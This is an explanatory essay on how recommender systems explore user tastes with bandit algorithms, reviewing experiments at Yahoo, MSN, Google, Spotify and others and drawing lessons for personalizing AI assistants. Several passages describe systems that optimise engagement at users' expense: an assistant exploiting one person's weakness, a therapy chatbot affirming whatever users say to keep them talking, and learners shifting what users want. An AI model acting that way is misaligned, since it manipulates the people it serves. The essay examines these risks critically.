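# What recommender systems' experiments on users teach about personalizing AI assistants

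## How a recommender explores, and how an assistant might

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as news stories, videos, products or posts, each user of a service sees. Most recommenders record what people click, watch or buy and adjust later choices to match. Some also experiment by showing a share of users an item whose appeal is uncertain, because the surest way to find out whether people want something is to offer it. AI assistants, the conversational programs that run on large language models, also have to work out a person's tastes and values if their makers want them to suit the individual. The closest evidence they have is the person's reactions to their replies. Recommenders have experimented on live users in this way since at least 2009, so their record is the obvious place to look for what an assistant should copy and avoid.

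### One visit at a time

The usual model of such a system is the contextual bandit, an algorithm that sees a situation, picks one option, observes the reaction to that option only, and learns from it. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine: a gambler in front of several machines learns what one of them pays only by playing it. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, described a version for the front page of Yahoo, then one of the most visited pages on the internet. Each visit runs through the same steps:

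1. **Context.** The system receives a description of the visitor and the available articles, as a list of numbers.
2. **Options.** It has a set of articles it could show.
3. **Choice.** It picks one, following its current policy, the rule that turns a situation into a choice or into probabilities of choices.
4. **Reward.** It receives a number that scores the reaction. At Yahoo this was 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
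5. **Update.** It revises its estimates before the next visitor arrives.

The reward step is difficult because a recommender gets feedback only on the article it showed. If a visitor ignores a story about tax, the system learns nothing about whether she would have opened the one about football. By contrast, a program that learns to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats receives the right answer after each guess, so it can tell how any other guess would have scored.

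Exploitation, in the technical sense, means choosing the option that currently looks best. Exploration means choosing a different one to learn about it, or to bring out an interest the user has not yet shown. Engineers measure how well a system balances the two by its *regret*, the difference between the total reward expected from making the best choice on every visit and the total expected from the system's own choices. Exploration usually increases regret at first and reduces it later.

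A system that never explores can get stuck on an inferior option. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A system that always takes the highest estimate will keep picking the first more or less forever. But five tries is very little evidence, and the third has a real chance of being the best.

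### Three rules for exploring

*Epsilon-greedy* is the simplest remedy. On a fixed share of visits (ε), the system picks at random among all the options, and on the rest it picks the current favourite. With K options, the favourite appears with probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each of the others with probability ε/K. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) uses this form in its experiments. In the example above, the rule would give the 400-in-1,000 option, which has almost no chance of being best, as many trials as the option that has been tried only five times.

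*Upper confidence bound* methods direct the trials better. For each option they add a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward, then choose the highest total:

score = estimated reward + α/√n

Here n is the number of times the system has shown the option, and α sets how much uncertainty counts. The bonus shrinks each time the system shows the option, so a rarely shown option rises in the ranking until the system tries it.

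*Thompson sampling*, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and shows the option with the highest draw. Each option therefore appears about as often as it is likely to be the best. In the example from Russo and colleagues, the 600-in-1,000 option would get about 82% of the next choices, the five-try option 18%, and the remaining option practically none.

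### A worked example

Suppose a news site has three headlines for one story and uses epsilon-greedy with ε at 30%. The favourite then appears on 80% of visits and each of the others on 10%. After 1,000 visits the log might look like this:

| Headline | Probability of showing | Showings | Clicks | Clicks ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.8 | 800 | 40 | 50 |
| Challenger | 0.1 | 100 | 8 | 80 |
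| Outsider | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 10 |

The favourite got far more clicks than the challenger, 40 to 8, but only because it was shown eight times as often. Dividing each headline's clicks by its probability of being shown corrects for this. The last column estimates how many clicks each headline would have earned if all 1,000 visitors had seen it, which is 80 for the challenger and 50 for the favourite.

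The 200 visits that went to the other two headlines produced nine clicks, probably one fewer than the favourite would have produced. That small loss made it possible to gain 30 extra clicks in every later thousand visits. Without exploration, the recommender would never have shown the challenger, and nobody would have discovered the possible gain.

Eight clicks are weak evidence, however. The margin of error on the challenger's estimate (one standard error) is about 27 clicks per thousand, nearly as large as its lead. If the same rates held over 10,000 visits, the lead would exceed three standard errors. On this evidence from eight clicks, epsilon-greedy immediately raises the challenger to 80% of visits and keeps the outsider at 10%. Thompson sampling, if it started with no information about the headlines, would give the challenger about 90% of visits and the outsider hardly any.

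The same division works for whole policies. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, write the estimate for a policy π as

value(π) = (1/N) × the sum of r/p over the visits where π would have made the choice that the system actually made

where N is the number of visits, r the reward and p the probability with which the system made its choice. An editor who wonders about showing the challenger to phone users and the favourite to everybody else can get an answer from the existing log, with no new experiment. By the team's reckoning, a billion policies can be compared in this way for the data cost of 21 conventional tests.

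The method requires the system to record p at the moment of choice. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated editors overriding a tenth of the choices, and logged each override as if the algorithm had picked it, predicted and real performance differed by a factor of three. The probability p must also never be zero, because the method cannot estimate the appeal of an item that nobody saw. Very small probabilities can make the estimate unstable. A click on an item with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing counts as a thousand clicks, so a few such clicks can dominate the result. In *Designing for the Next Click*, Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026) name this instability as a weakness of their own system, a bandit at the American retailer Target.

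### What a bandit is not

An A/B test splits users at random between two fixed versions of a service. After a set period, the service compares the average results and keeps the better version. A bandit algorithm shifts users towards the option that is performing better while the trial is still running, and it can choose different options for different users. Services often use an A/B test to check whether a bandit performs better than the previous system.

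Reinforcement learning over many steps differs in that a choice can change the situation the system meets next, and the system learns to maximise the reward of the whole sequence. This difference matters more for assistants. Murphy's (2024) *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the contextual bandit as the special case in which the next context does not depend on what the system did. For a news page, this means assuming that what it shows visitors today does not affect what tomorrow's visitors will want.

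That assumption simplifies the model, but real visitors depart from it. In one small example, Yahoo's engineers suspected that people become less likely to click an article the more often they see it, so they counted a person's repeated views of the same article as a single visit. A bandit scores each choice separately and can't plan ahead to change its users. But it can still change them by accident and then learn from their changed behavior.

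### Yahoo and MSN

LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues proposed for Yahoo, became a standard. It estimates the chance that a visitor will click an article as a weighted sum of the visitor's features, then adds an uncertainty bonus, which is large when the visitor resembles few of the people who have already seen the article. At Yahoo, it chose among stories from a pool that human editors selected and refreshed every hour. The context was only six numbers per visitor, which the engineers derived from more than a thousand facts about age, sex, place and browsing.

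LinUCB's best-known result is 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy rule that ignored who the visitor was. The researchers estimated this from a log of Yahoo traffic from May 2009, when the site had shown randomly chosen articles to a slice of its visitors. They went through a week of the log, about 36 million events, and kept only the visits where LinUCB would have chosen the article that was shown. Because the articles had been chosen at random, these visits were a fair sample. LinUCB also beat, by about 11%, the best that any policy treating all visitors alike could have done with hindsight, which is good evidence that knowing something about the visitor helped.

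*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) soon confirmed the method on live traffic. Three epsilon-greedy models, one of them a contextual bandit, served real Yahoo visitors, each with around two million views a day or more. Replaying the random log preserved the models' relative standing in live traffic. Collecting that log meant showing many people a random story, and the random slice of traffic produced some 40 million events in ten days of November 2009.

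Microsoft went further and used a contextual bandit system, its Decision Service, to order the stories on the home page of MSN, the company's news portal. With ε set at 33%, the system chose at random on a third of its decisions, among stories that editors had already approved. It published a new model every five minutes. In a live A/B test against the editors' own ordering, Agarwal and colleagues report over 25% more clicks on one segment of the page across two weeks, and 5.3% more on another segment with ten times the traffic. MSN made the system the default for logged-in users in early 2016. Frequent retraining mattered, since a policy trained on one day and then frozen got only 73% as many clicks as a fresh policy the next day, and 46% the day after.

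These gains are real, but the comparison was between editors and a system that learned, personalised and explored all at once, so it does not show how much the exploring contributed. Clicks were also both what the system maximised and the main measure of its success. The MSN team did check that sessions per user and average session length held steady or rose, and took this as a sign that clicks were in line with longer-term goals. Those checks have some value, but they still measure engagement, meaning observed use, and do not distinguish a reader who regrets a half-hour session from one who enjoyed it.

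Target's 2026 system still follows this pattern. It uses LinUCB to choose and rank seven of eighteen product carousels, with clicks as the reward, and it raised click-through by 4.9% on the web and 2.4% in the app. But Loh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that several popular neural-network designs don't explore and may get stuck on a poor policy. Harm from such a system can hardly count as evidence against exploration.

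### From the news page to the assistant

The parts of the loop carry over to an assistant fairly directly:

| Part | News recommender | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Age, place, past clicks | The conversation so far, plus stored memory of earlier ones |
| Option | An article | A reply, a tone, or a suggestion nobody asked for |
| Reward | A click | A rating, a follow-up message, a return visit |
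| Update | New estimates of click rates | Further training of the model, or a new note about this user |

Microsoft's team had designed a version of this in 2016 for a technical-support service. The context was the dialogue so far, the option was a pointer to a possible solution, and the system was penalized whenever the customer asked for a human. The results were too preliminary to report. This reward would not distinguish a customer whose problem was solved from one who gave up without asking for a human.

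Researchers have since applied each part of the loop to language models. *OLIVIA* (2026) treats a software agent's next action as the option. In *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026), the bandit chooses which stored records about a user the model reads before it answers, and the reward is how well the reply compares with a reference answer. The closest match to a personal assistant is the tutoring system in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026). For each question a student asks, the system picks two of six teaching styles, shows an answer in each, and learns from which one the student prefers. The students in that study are language models with hidden preferences. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that researchers have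 tested many exploration schemes only in simplified settings, and that the schemes may fail in fast-changing or safety-critical ones. The case for assistants that explore therefore depends heavily on results from recommenders.

The comparison between recommenders and assistants is imperfect. A news page has about twenty articles to choose from, while an assistant could write any of countless replies, each with a tiny probability, and estimates that divide by such probabilities are useless. Choosing among a handful of styles, as the tutoring study does, avoids this problem but limits exploration to the styles somebody thought to list. Rewards are also harder to interpret. A follow-up question may mean that the answer was interesting or that it failed. The MSN system waited ten minutes for a click before it learned from a visit, but a user may return to an assistant days later, after dozens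 of replies that could each have caused the return. Most important, an assistant's reply affects what the person types next, so the bandit's assumption that choices don't affect the next context fails within a single conversation.

An assistant can also learn at two levels, about its users as a whole and about one person. Recommenders tended to blend the two. In Yahoo's system, one visitor's clicks changed the predictions for others, and the page was personal because a shared formula used each visitor's six numbers. An assistant's maker can likewise train the model on reactions from all its users, such as thumbs-up ratings. The assistant can also learn about a single user through notes that affect nobody else.

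A recommender gets far more data from its users than an assistant gets from one person. In a replay of MSN's traffic, the learning system overtook the editors' ordering after 65,000 interactions, which a busy site collects in about a minute. Somebody who exchanged ten messages a day with an assistant would need almost eighteen years to supply as many. An assistant learning about one person therefore has to use data from other people too. The tutoring system does this by learning from completed sessions what kinds of student there are, then using a new student's first few choices to judge which kind this is.

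The two approaches also carry different risks. A system that learns across all users can pick up a habit that pleases most of them and apply it to everyone, but its large log lets an investigator compare groups. A system that learns about one person can find what works on that person in particular, including a weakness, and an investigator has no identical person to use as a control.

Three views of the evidence on recommenders lead to different advice for assistants. The first is that exploration serves users, because trying uncertain options turns up better content and new interests that a system would miss if it only recommended current favourites. The best evidence for this view comes from live tests at Google. The second is that the reward is at fault, because a system trained to maximise clicks or time spent will find whatever increases them, whether or not it is good for the user,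 however carefully it explores. The third and most pessimistic view is that any system that learns from people also learns to change them, because whichever reward its makers choose, the system can increase it by shifting what users want.

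## The case that exploration serves users

The people who run large recommenders argue that without exploration, popular items get more clicks and are therefore shown more often, while new items stay unseen. The same feedback loop narrows what each person gets. Somebody who watches a few cooking videos is shown more of them, and then has little chance to reveal an interest in anything else. Minmin Chen of Google said in a 2022 talk, *Exploration in Recommender Systems*, that this "pigeonholes users to contents they are already familiar with". Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues modelled how such loops can lead to echo chambers in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), and *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* describes a large experiment at Facebook in which countering the effect could increase engagement.

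In the talk, Chen distinguishes *user exploration*, which offers people topics outside their known interests, from *item exploration*, which shows new or little-known items to people whose known interests they seem to fit. (Chen calls the latter system exploration, and adds online exploration, which uses people's reactions in real time to reduce the system's errors in both.) When user exploration works, it benefits the person who received the unfamiliar item. Item exploration mostly benefits later viewers, since the first viewers do the testing. The two kinds therefore need different experiments.

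Engineers have usually treated exploration as something that makes recommendations worse for today's users so that the model improves later. Chen and others at Google argue that it can also help today's users, because people tire of getting the same thing. Research on music gives this some support. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) cites studies in which people's liking for a piece rises with its unfamiliarity, then falls. If that holds more widely, a recommender can offer too little novelty or too much.

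### Paying the system for discoveries

*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested the argument on a Google platform with billions of users. The platform's recommender used reinforcement learning. For each user, it gave each of 10 million items a probability of selection, then picked a few hundred candidates for a separate system to rank. The team compared two ways of making the recommender explore more.

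*Entropy regularization* adds a bonus for randomness to what the system maximises in training:

objective = expected total reward + α × H, where H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of recommending item a. The entropy H is highest when all items are equally likely, so a larger α pushes the system towards choosing at random.

The alternative leaves randomness alone and changes the reward:

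- new reward = c × R, if the item opens a new interest for this user
- new reward = R, otherwise

R is the reward the system would normally give the item, including a discounted share of what the user enjoyed afterwards. In the live test, c was 4. The system had grouped items into 10,000 topics, and an item counted as opening a new interest if the user had not engaged with anything on its topic in the past seven days. Because the bonus multiplies R, an unfamiliar item that the user ignores still earns nothing, whereas a bonus added to R would have rewarded novelty whether or not anybody liked it.

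The team first compared the versions on logged data from close to a billion user histories, then ran them live:

| Version | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Topic serendipity | Live effect on "enjoyment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | (baseline) |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 | No significant gain |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | Slightly worse |
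| Multiplied reward | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Significant gain |

Accuracy measures how well the system's top 50 items match what users later consumed. Diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that come from different topics. Serendipity is the share of recommended items that the user liked and that came from a topic outside the user's history.

The methods in the last two rows produced almost exactly the same diversity. The entropy bonus had no effect on enjoyment, and much of the variety it added was irrelevant to the person who received it. People did respond to the variety from the multiplied reward. Over its six weeks live, users engaged with more topics each week than the control group did, and the gap kept widening. They also came back to the platform on more days. The kind of novelty also mattered, since enjoyment did not change when the team defined a discovery as a new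 creator instead of a new topic.

In a further two-week test, Google marked the items in each user's history that had been both surprising and welcome. Compared with a control group that already had the multiplied reward, this raised enjoyment and return days again, and more casual users became core users. Casual users are active on one to four of the past fourteen days, and core users are much more active. Google treated this conversion as its broadest sign of a better long-term experience. But the final activity level covers only the fourteen days of the test, so it can't show whether people stayed that active afterward.

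The main result is limited evidence about exploration for two reasons. First, the control system already picked some of its candidates at random, so the test compared more exploration with less rather than with none. Second, more than a third of the "new" interests were topics the user had already engaged with in the past year. With the seven-day window, 19% of cases in the data earned the multiplier, but only 12% did with a one-year window. Users may well be glad to be reminded of an old interest, but that achieves less than helping them discover a new one.

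The experiment also supports the rival view that the reward matters most. Two systems with different rewards offered equally varied recommendations, and one did better than the other.

### Finding an audience for new videos

Item exploration is harder to test because both groups in an ordinary A/B test draw on the same stock of videos. Suppose users in the exploring group try an unknown video on bookbinding and like it. The system then starts recommending it to the control group as well, which benefits from the discovery without having been shown the videos that users disliked. Such tests therefore tend to show that exploration does nothing for engagement or reduces it, even if everyone is better off in the long run.

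In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested exploration on a Google short-video platform by splitting both the users and the videos into groups. Each group of users could see only its own group of videos, so videos discovered through exploration in one group could not reach users in another. If a group has the same share of the videos as of the users, each video gets about as much exploratory traffic as it would if the whole platform explored. The team counted the videos that found an audience, meaning those that passed a given number of positive reactions. Over three months, exploration increased that count by about 50% at most of the thresholds tested.

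That result doesn't show whether users benefit from a larger stock of videos. To test this, the team removed a random part of the stock from some users' recommendations for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, with satisfaction predicted by a model trained on survey answers. Together, the two experiments suggest that exploration enlarges the stock of videos worth recommending and that a larger stock keeps more people satisfied.

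The weak point is the link between them. Removing videos at random takes away established favourites along with obscure ones, while exploration mostly adds videos that would otherwise have remained obscure. An average video may be worth more to users than one of these additions, so the removal test may overstate what exploration contributes. The test could also miss part of the benefit, because four weeks is too short for creators to give up because nobody sees their work. The study makes a good case that exploration helps users in the long run, but it does not measure by how much.

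*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later addition to YouTube's system, a filter that withholds a new video from viewers who seem unlikely to enjoy it. The system uses the reactions so far to estimate the video's average satisfaction rate and the uncertainty in that estimate. It then withholds the video from any user whose predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below the average. In a live test that again split users and videos together, exploratory showings fell by 20%, the stock of recommendable videos grew by 10%, and satisfaction with the explored videos rose. Exploration can therefore give the first viewers of new videos a better experience than a simpler system would.

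### Live tests in 2025 and 2026

Spotify's home page shows shelves of music and podcasts to more than 600 million users. Most past listening is to music, so a system that matches past listening will offer few podcasts. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, built a bandit that chooses the mix of content. It uses the user's history, device, time of day and day of the week to set a target share for each type. A second step fills the page with shelves, balancing their predicted appeal against closeness to the target. The reward is 1 if the user plays anything from the page and 0 if not.

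The bandit explores on 1.5% of its decisions. The team tried drawing the exploratory mixes evenly from all those available, and from a bell curve centred on the user's past listening. The bell curve worked better, because an even draw often produced pages too far from what the person liked. In the live test, the control group got mixes based on their previous 90 days of listening. Compared with that group, plays per podcast recommendation were 36.6% higher, plays per recommendation overall were 3.93% higher, and total minutes streamed were 1.28% higher. Spotify deployed the system in March 2025.

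The advantage of the bell curve fits Google's finding that randomness does little good unless it stays close to the person's tastes. The live gains are weaker evidence for exploration. The control system did not learn from context, so much of the improvement could come from using the day, time and device rather than from exploration. Feijer and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward captures only short-term engagement.

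A test at the Chinese retailer JD isolates the effect of exploration better. *DEGR* (2026) describes a new system for ordering products on JD's home page, which the company tested with and without a component that encourages exploration. Over seven days, the full system raised the click-through rate by 1.22%, compared with 0.72% without that component. Both versions raised page views by 0.20%. Exploration seems to account for the difference in clicks, though a week of clicks is weak evidence of whether shoppers were better off.

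Google has since used language models to propose new interests. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a model reads the titles of videos a person has watched, describes the person's interests in words and suggests related topics that would be new. In a test lasting over 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04%, and the number of active users and the number of users with several lasting topics of interest each rose by 0.03%. These effects are tiny, although on a service with billions of users they add up to many people. Most of the gain in satisfied watch time came from casual users, the group that had also responded in 2021.

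In the same test, videos from the suggested new topics were 13.6% more likely to be watched, once shown, than videos from the person's existing interests. But they were also shown 41% less often, because the ranking system that made the final choice tended to score them low. The new-topic videos that were shown had therefore passed a stricter selection, which could explain some or all of the difference. The higher watch rate alone doesn't show that people want far more novelty than they get.

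Another Google team found that exploration can go wrong when the reward is too simple. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model to suggest the new topics users would react to best. The model soon kept proposing a few reliable words, such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys". The team then used one model to propose many unfamiliar topics and a second, trained on the reactions of users with similar histories, to pick the most promising. In live tests, people engaged with more topics and finished more of the videos they saw.

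*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reviews live experiments on news sites. One learning system it covers improved both clicks and the variety of articles read, but adding exploration did not bring the expected gains. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) questions the common assumption that more exploration stays desirable until performance drops sharply.

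The newer results mostly agree with the earlier ones. Exploration that stays near a person's tastes can raise engagement, usually by a little. The newer results add less support for the claim about long-term benefit, because most of the experiments lasted about a month or less and several changed other things at the same time. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a more suitable measure, which Spotify used in a test of its podcast recommendations. The company tracked how much people listened to a newly discovered show over the next 60 days, which at least distinguishes lasting interest from a single click made out of curiosity.

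### Whether more use means better service

In all of this work, the platform decides what counts as success. Chen and colleagues say their main measure captures users' overall enjoyment but do not explain how they calculated it. The team that split the work between two language models treats finishing videos as a sign of satisfaction. In *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that more people spent over ten minutes a day on the platform, and take this as evidence that surprising recommendations satisfy users. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (2025), a study at the Chinese shopping site Taobao, uses the number of people who scroll past more than 200 items as its main measure of engagement. Somebody who scrolls that far may be enjoying the search or failing to find what they came for.

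Other operators have looked for measures closer to what a user might value. *PIE* (2023) describes a system that uses Thompson sampling to introduce people to new video creators. Its measure is the number of "meaningful" connections that users form with those creators, but the engineers decide which connections are meaningful.

What counts as "discovery" depends on how the platform defines it. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) calls a podcast "habitual" if the user has listened to it for at least ten minutes in the past 28 days. Any other podcast can count as a discovery, including one the user once followed and then dropped.

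The move from casual to core is the most troubling of these measures. Someone who used to open the app three days a fortnight and now opens it almost every day may have found videos she loves, or she may have picked up a habit she would like to break. Her record would look the same either way. Google's own summary of *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Le and colleagues, 2021) refers to "helping platforms convert users" and describes serendipity as a quality that "changes user states", language that a critic of the industry could use almost unchanged. Casual users are, by definition, people who had so far chosen to spend little time on the platform, and some of them may have had good reasons.

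Defenders of exploration can point out that users in the six-week test branched out into more topics, which one would not expect if the system had merely found each person's weak spot. This point is fair but not decisive, because a steady supply of fresh topics could also be what makes an app hard to stop using.

Asking users provides a better reply. *Familiarizing with Music* cites studies in which people rated recommendations as more useful and satisfying when they included something new. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, a behavioural study of more than 600 people, mixing in some exploration had little effect on short-term satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day live test of a recommender that learned from users' answers to questionnaires. Stated satisfaction, watch time and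 the rate at which people came back all rose. That test did not involve exploration, but it shows that engagement and stated satisfaction can rise together, so a rise in use does not prove that a platform is taking advantage of its users.

Surveys also strengthen the four-week test by Su and colleagues, since its outcome depends partly on what people said about their experience. But the number of "satisfied daily users" rises both when daily visitors become happier and when people who were already satisfied visit more often. Surveys inside an app also miss people who have left it, and a viewer who enjoyed the last video may still regret spending the evening watching. The most direct test would be to ask people some weeks later whether they are glad of their new interests and the time they now spend on them. Neither of Google's two main studies reports doing this.

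## The case that the reward does the harm

People who blame the reward start from this gap between what users do and what they are later glad to have done. They see exploration as only a way to search, so they think exploring less would not correct a badly chosen reward.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, makes a recent version of the argument. Quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are immediate, frequent and similar from person to person. A system that learns from behaviour therefore learns mainly about these reactions and shows people more of what triggers them, even if nobody at the company intended it. Lerman attributes both political hostility and poor mental health among teenagers to this process, but accepts that researchers still dispute how far social media causes the latter.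 Her paper offers no new data, so the argument depends on other people's models and field trials.

### One explorer, two rewards

Suppose a video service has two items to offer a user. A compilation of celebrity quarrels holds her for 40 minutes, and on reflection she puts its worth at 1. A lesson on repairing a bicycle holds her for 10 minutes, and she puts its worth at 5. The service uses epsilon-greedy with ε at 20%, so the current favourite appears on 90 of every 100 visits and the other item on 10. Once the system has tried each item a few times, it settles into one of two patterns:

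| Reward | Favourite | Minutes per 100 visits | Worth to the user per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | Quarrels | 3,700 | 140 |
| Worth on reflection | Bicycle lesson | 1,300 | 460 |

The algorithm, the items and the amount of exploration are the same in both rows, and the system reaches opposite choices.

With the wrong reward, exploration can leave the user worse off than no exploration. If the service had started with the bicycle lesson and never tried anything else, 100 visits would have been worth 500 to her. A system rewarded for minutes finds the quarrels only by experimenting, and 100 visits are then worth 140. With the better reward, the same experimenting helps a user whose service started with the quarrels, raising the value of her 100 visits from 100 to 460.

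A service can record minutes automatically, but it can learn what a visit was worth to users only by asking them or guessing from other signs. Most services therefore start with minutes, clicks or something similar, and assume that people spend time on what they value.

### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how that assumption fails. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

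In the model, each user has an impulsive side ("system 1") and a reflective side ("system 2"), and only the reflective side's preferences count as what the person really wants. The user goes through a stream of items one at a time. If an item appeals to her impulsive side, she moves on to the next one without thinking. If it does not, her reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it correctly foresees how the impulsive side will behave. Four numbers describe the situation:

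- **v** is the average worth of an item to her reflective side while she is still interested.
- **W** is the worth of whatever else she could be doing in that time.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that she is still interested.
- **p** is the chance that an item appeals to her impulsive side. The researchers call this "moreishness", after the British word for food that makes you want more.

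A session has two phases. While she is interested, she sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After she has had enough, she keeps going for as long as each item catches her impulsive side. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

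If the expected benefit is below zero, she stays away and both quantities are zero.

Take W = 1 and v = 2, and let the platform change its content in different ways:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| More moreish still | 0.91 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

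The platform can see how many items the user views but not how much she benefits. The last two rows would count as equal successes in an A/B test because both double the length of a session, although one doubles the user's benefit and the other removes it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. While she still gains something, making the content more moreish lengthens her sessions, so the platform keeps doing it until her benefit reaches zero. If the content became any more moreish, she would quit. The researchers see this pattern in heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

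In the model, engagement can also benefit users. Suppose that more moreish items tend to be better, with v rising from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1. The user's benefit then grows until a session reaches about 12 items, and falls to zero at about 30. Up to about 12 items, a platform that maximised engagement would serve its users well, but it could not tell from its own figures when it had passed that point.

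The platform in this model sells no advertising and aims only to make its users happy. It still harms them because it assumes that their behaviour shows what they want, so replacing greedy managers with well-meaning ones would not solve the problem. Many makers of AI assistants say they want to help their users, but they could still mistake a long conversation for a useful one.

Some of the model's assumptions are questionable. It assumes that what people want on reflection is what they really want, but people can be snobbish on reflection, and someone who says she should watch fewer quarrels may have enjoyed them without any harm. It also assumes that users' wants are fixed, so it cannot represent a platform that changes them.

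### What it takes to steer such a system

The user could try to train the system herself by ignoring the quarrels. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how hard that would be. Her reflective side decides whether to start an item, and her impulsive side decides how long to stay. The algorithm learns from her choices what kind of user she is and shows her whatever will hold her longest.

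In the example above, the quarrels hold her four times as long as the lesson. By Shirali's formula, the lesson becomes the better choice for the algorithm only if she accepts the quarrels less than one time in four. Each time she refuses, she gives up the modest enjoyment of the quarrels, and the better recommendations come later, so refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon, and that those who plan over a shorter period end up serving the algorithm's goal instead of their own. If most people really do prefer the quarrels, the algorithm will start by assuming that she does too, and she will have to work harder to show that she is different.

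Adding a button that gives a user nothing and takes a little effort to press lets her signal to the algorithm that she objects to an item, so she doesn't have to plan nearly as far ahead. Shirali also applies the analysis to chatbots. A student may benefit from a long conversation when an engineer wants a quick answer, and a therapy chatbot may keep people talking by affirming whatever they say, even if this delays their progress. The model assumes that users know how the algorithm will respond to them, but real users have to guess, so their burden is probably heavier than the theory implies.

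### What engagement ranking selects

The clearest test of whether engagement matches what people say they want comes from Twitter (now X). In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had 806 American users install a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each user, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

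The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary; by convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. Compared with the newest tweets, the ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the tweeter's political opponents (0.24 SD). Readers felt angrier (0.27 SD) and thought worse of the other political side (0.17 SD). They also felt slightly happier (0.12 SD). When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, they rated the ranked political tweets lower than the newest political tweets (0.18 SD). Across tweets of all kinds, they rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher (0.06 SD).

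The evidence against engagement ranking is fairly strong for politics and weak for everything else. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on Twitter, even though its choice of political tweets, at least, went against their stated preferences.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different reward. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, and it made readers happier. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People had in effect asked for a more comfortable feed, which might confirm what they already believed. The team reduced this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. The simulation had only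 about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so it cannot show what a full system with this reward would do.

The type of engagement a platform rewards may matter too. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. It used a language model to label posts by the values they expressed, such as caring, tradition or security, and compared these with the values each user said they held. Posts from the accounts people followed broadly matched their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts the algorithm promoted from that pool ran slightly against users' values, with an average correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study Republicans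 showed a slight match.

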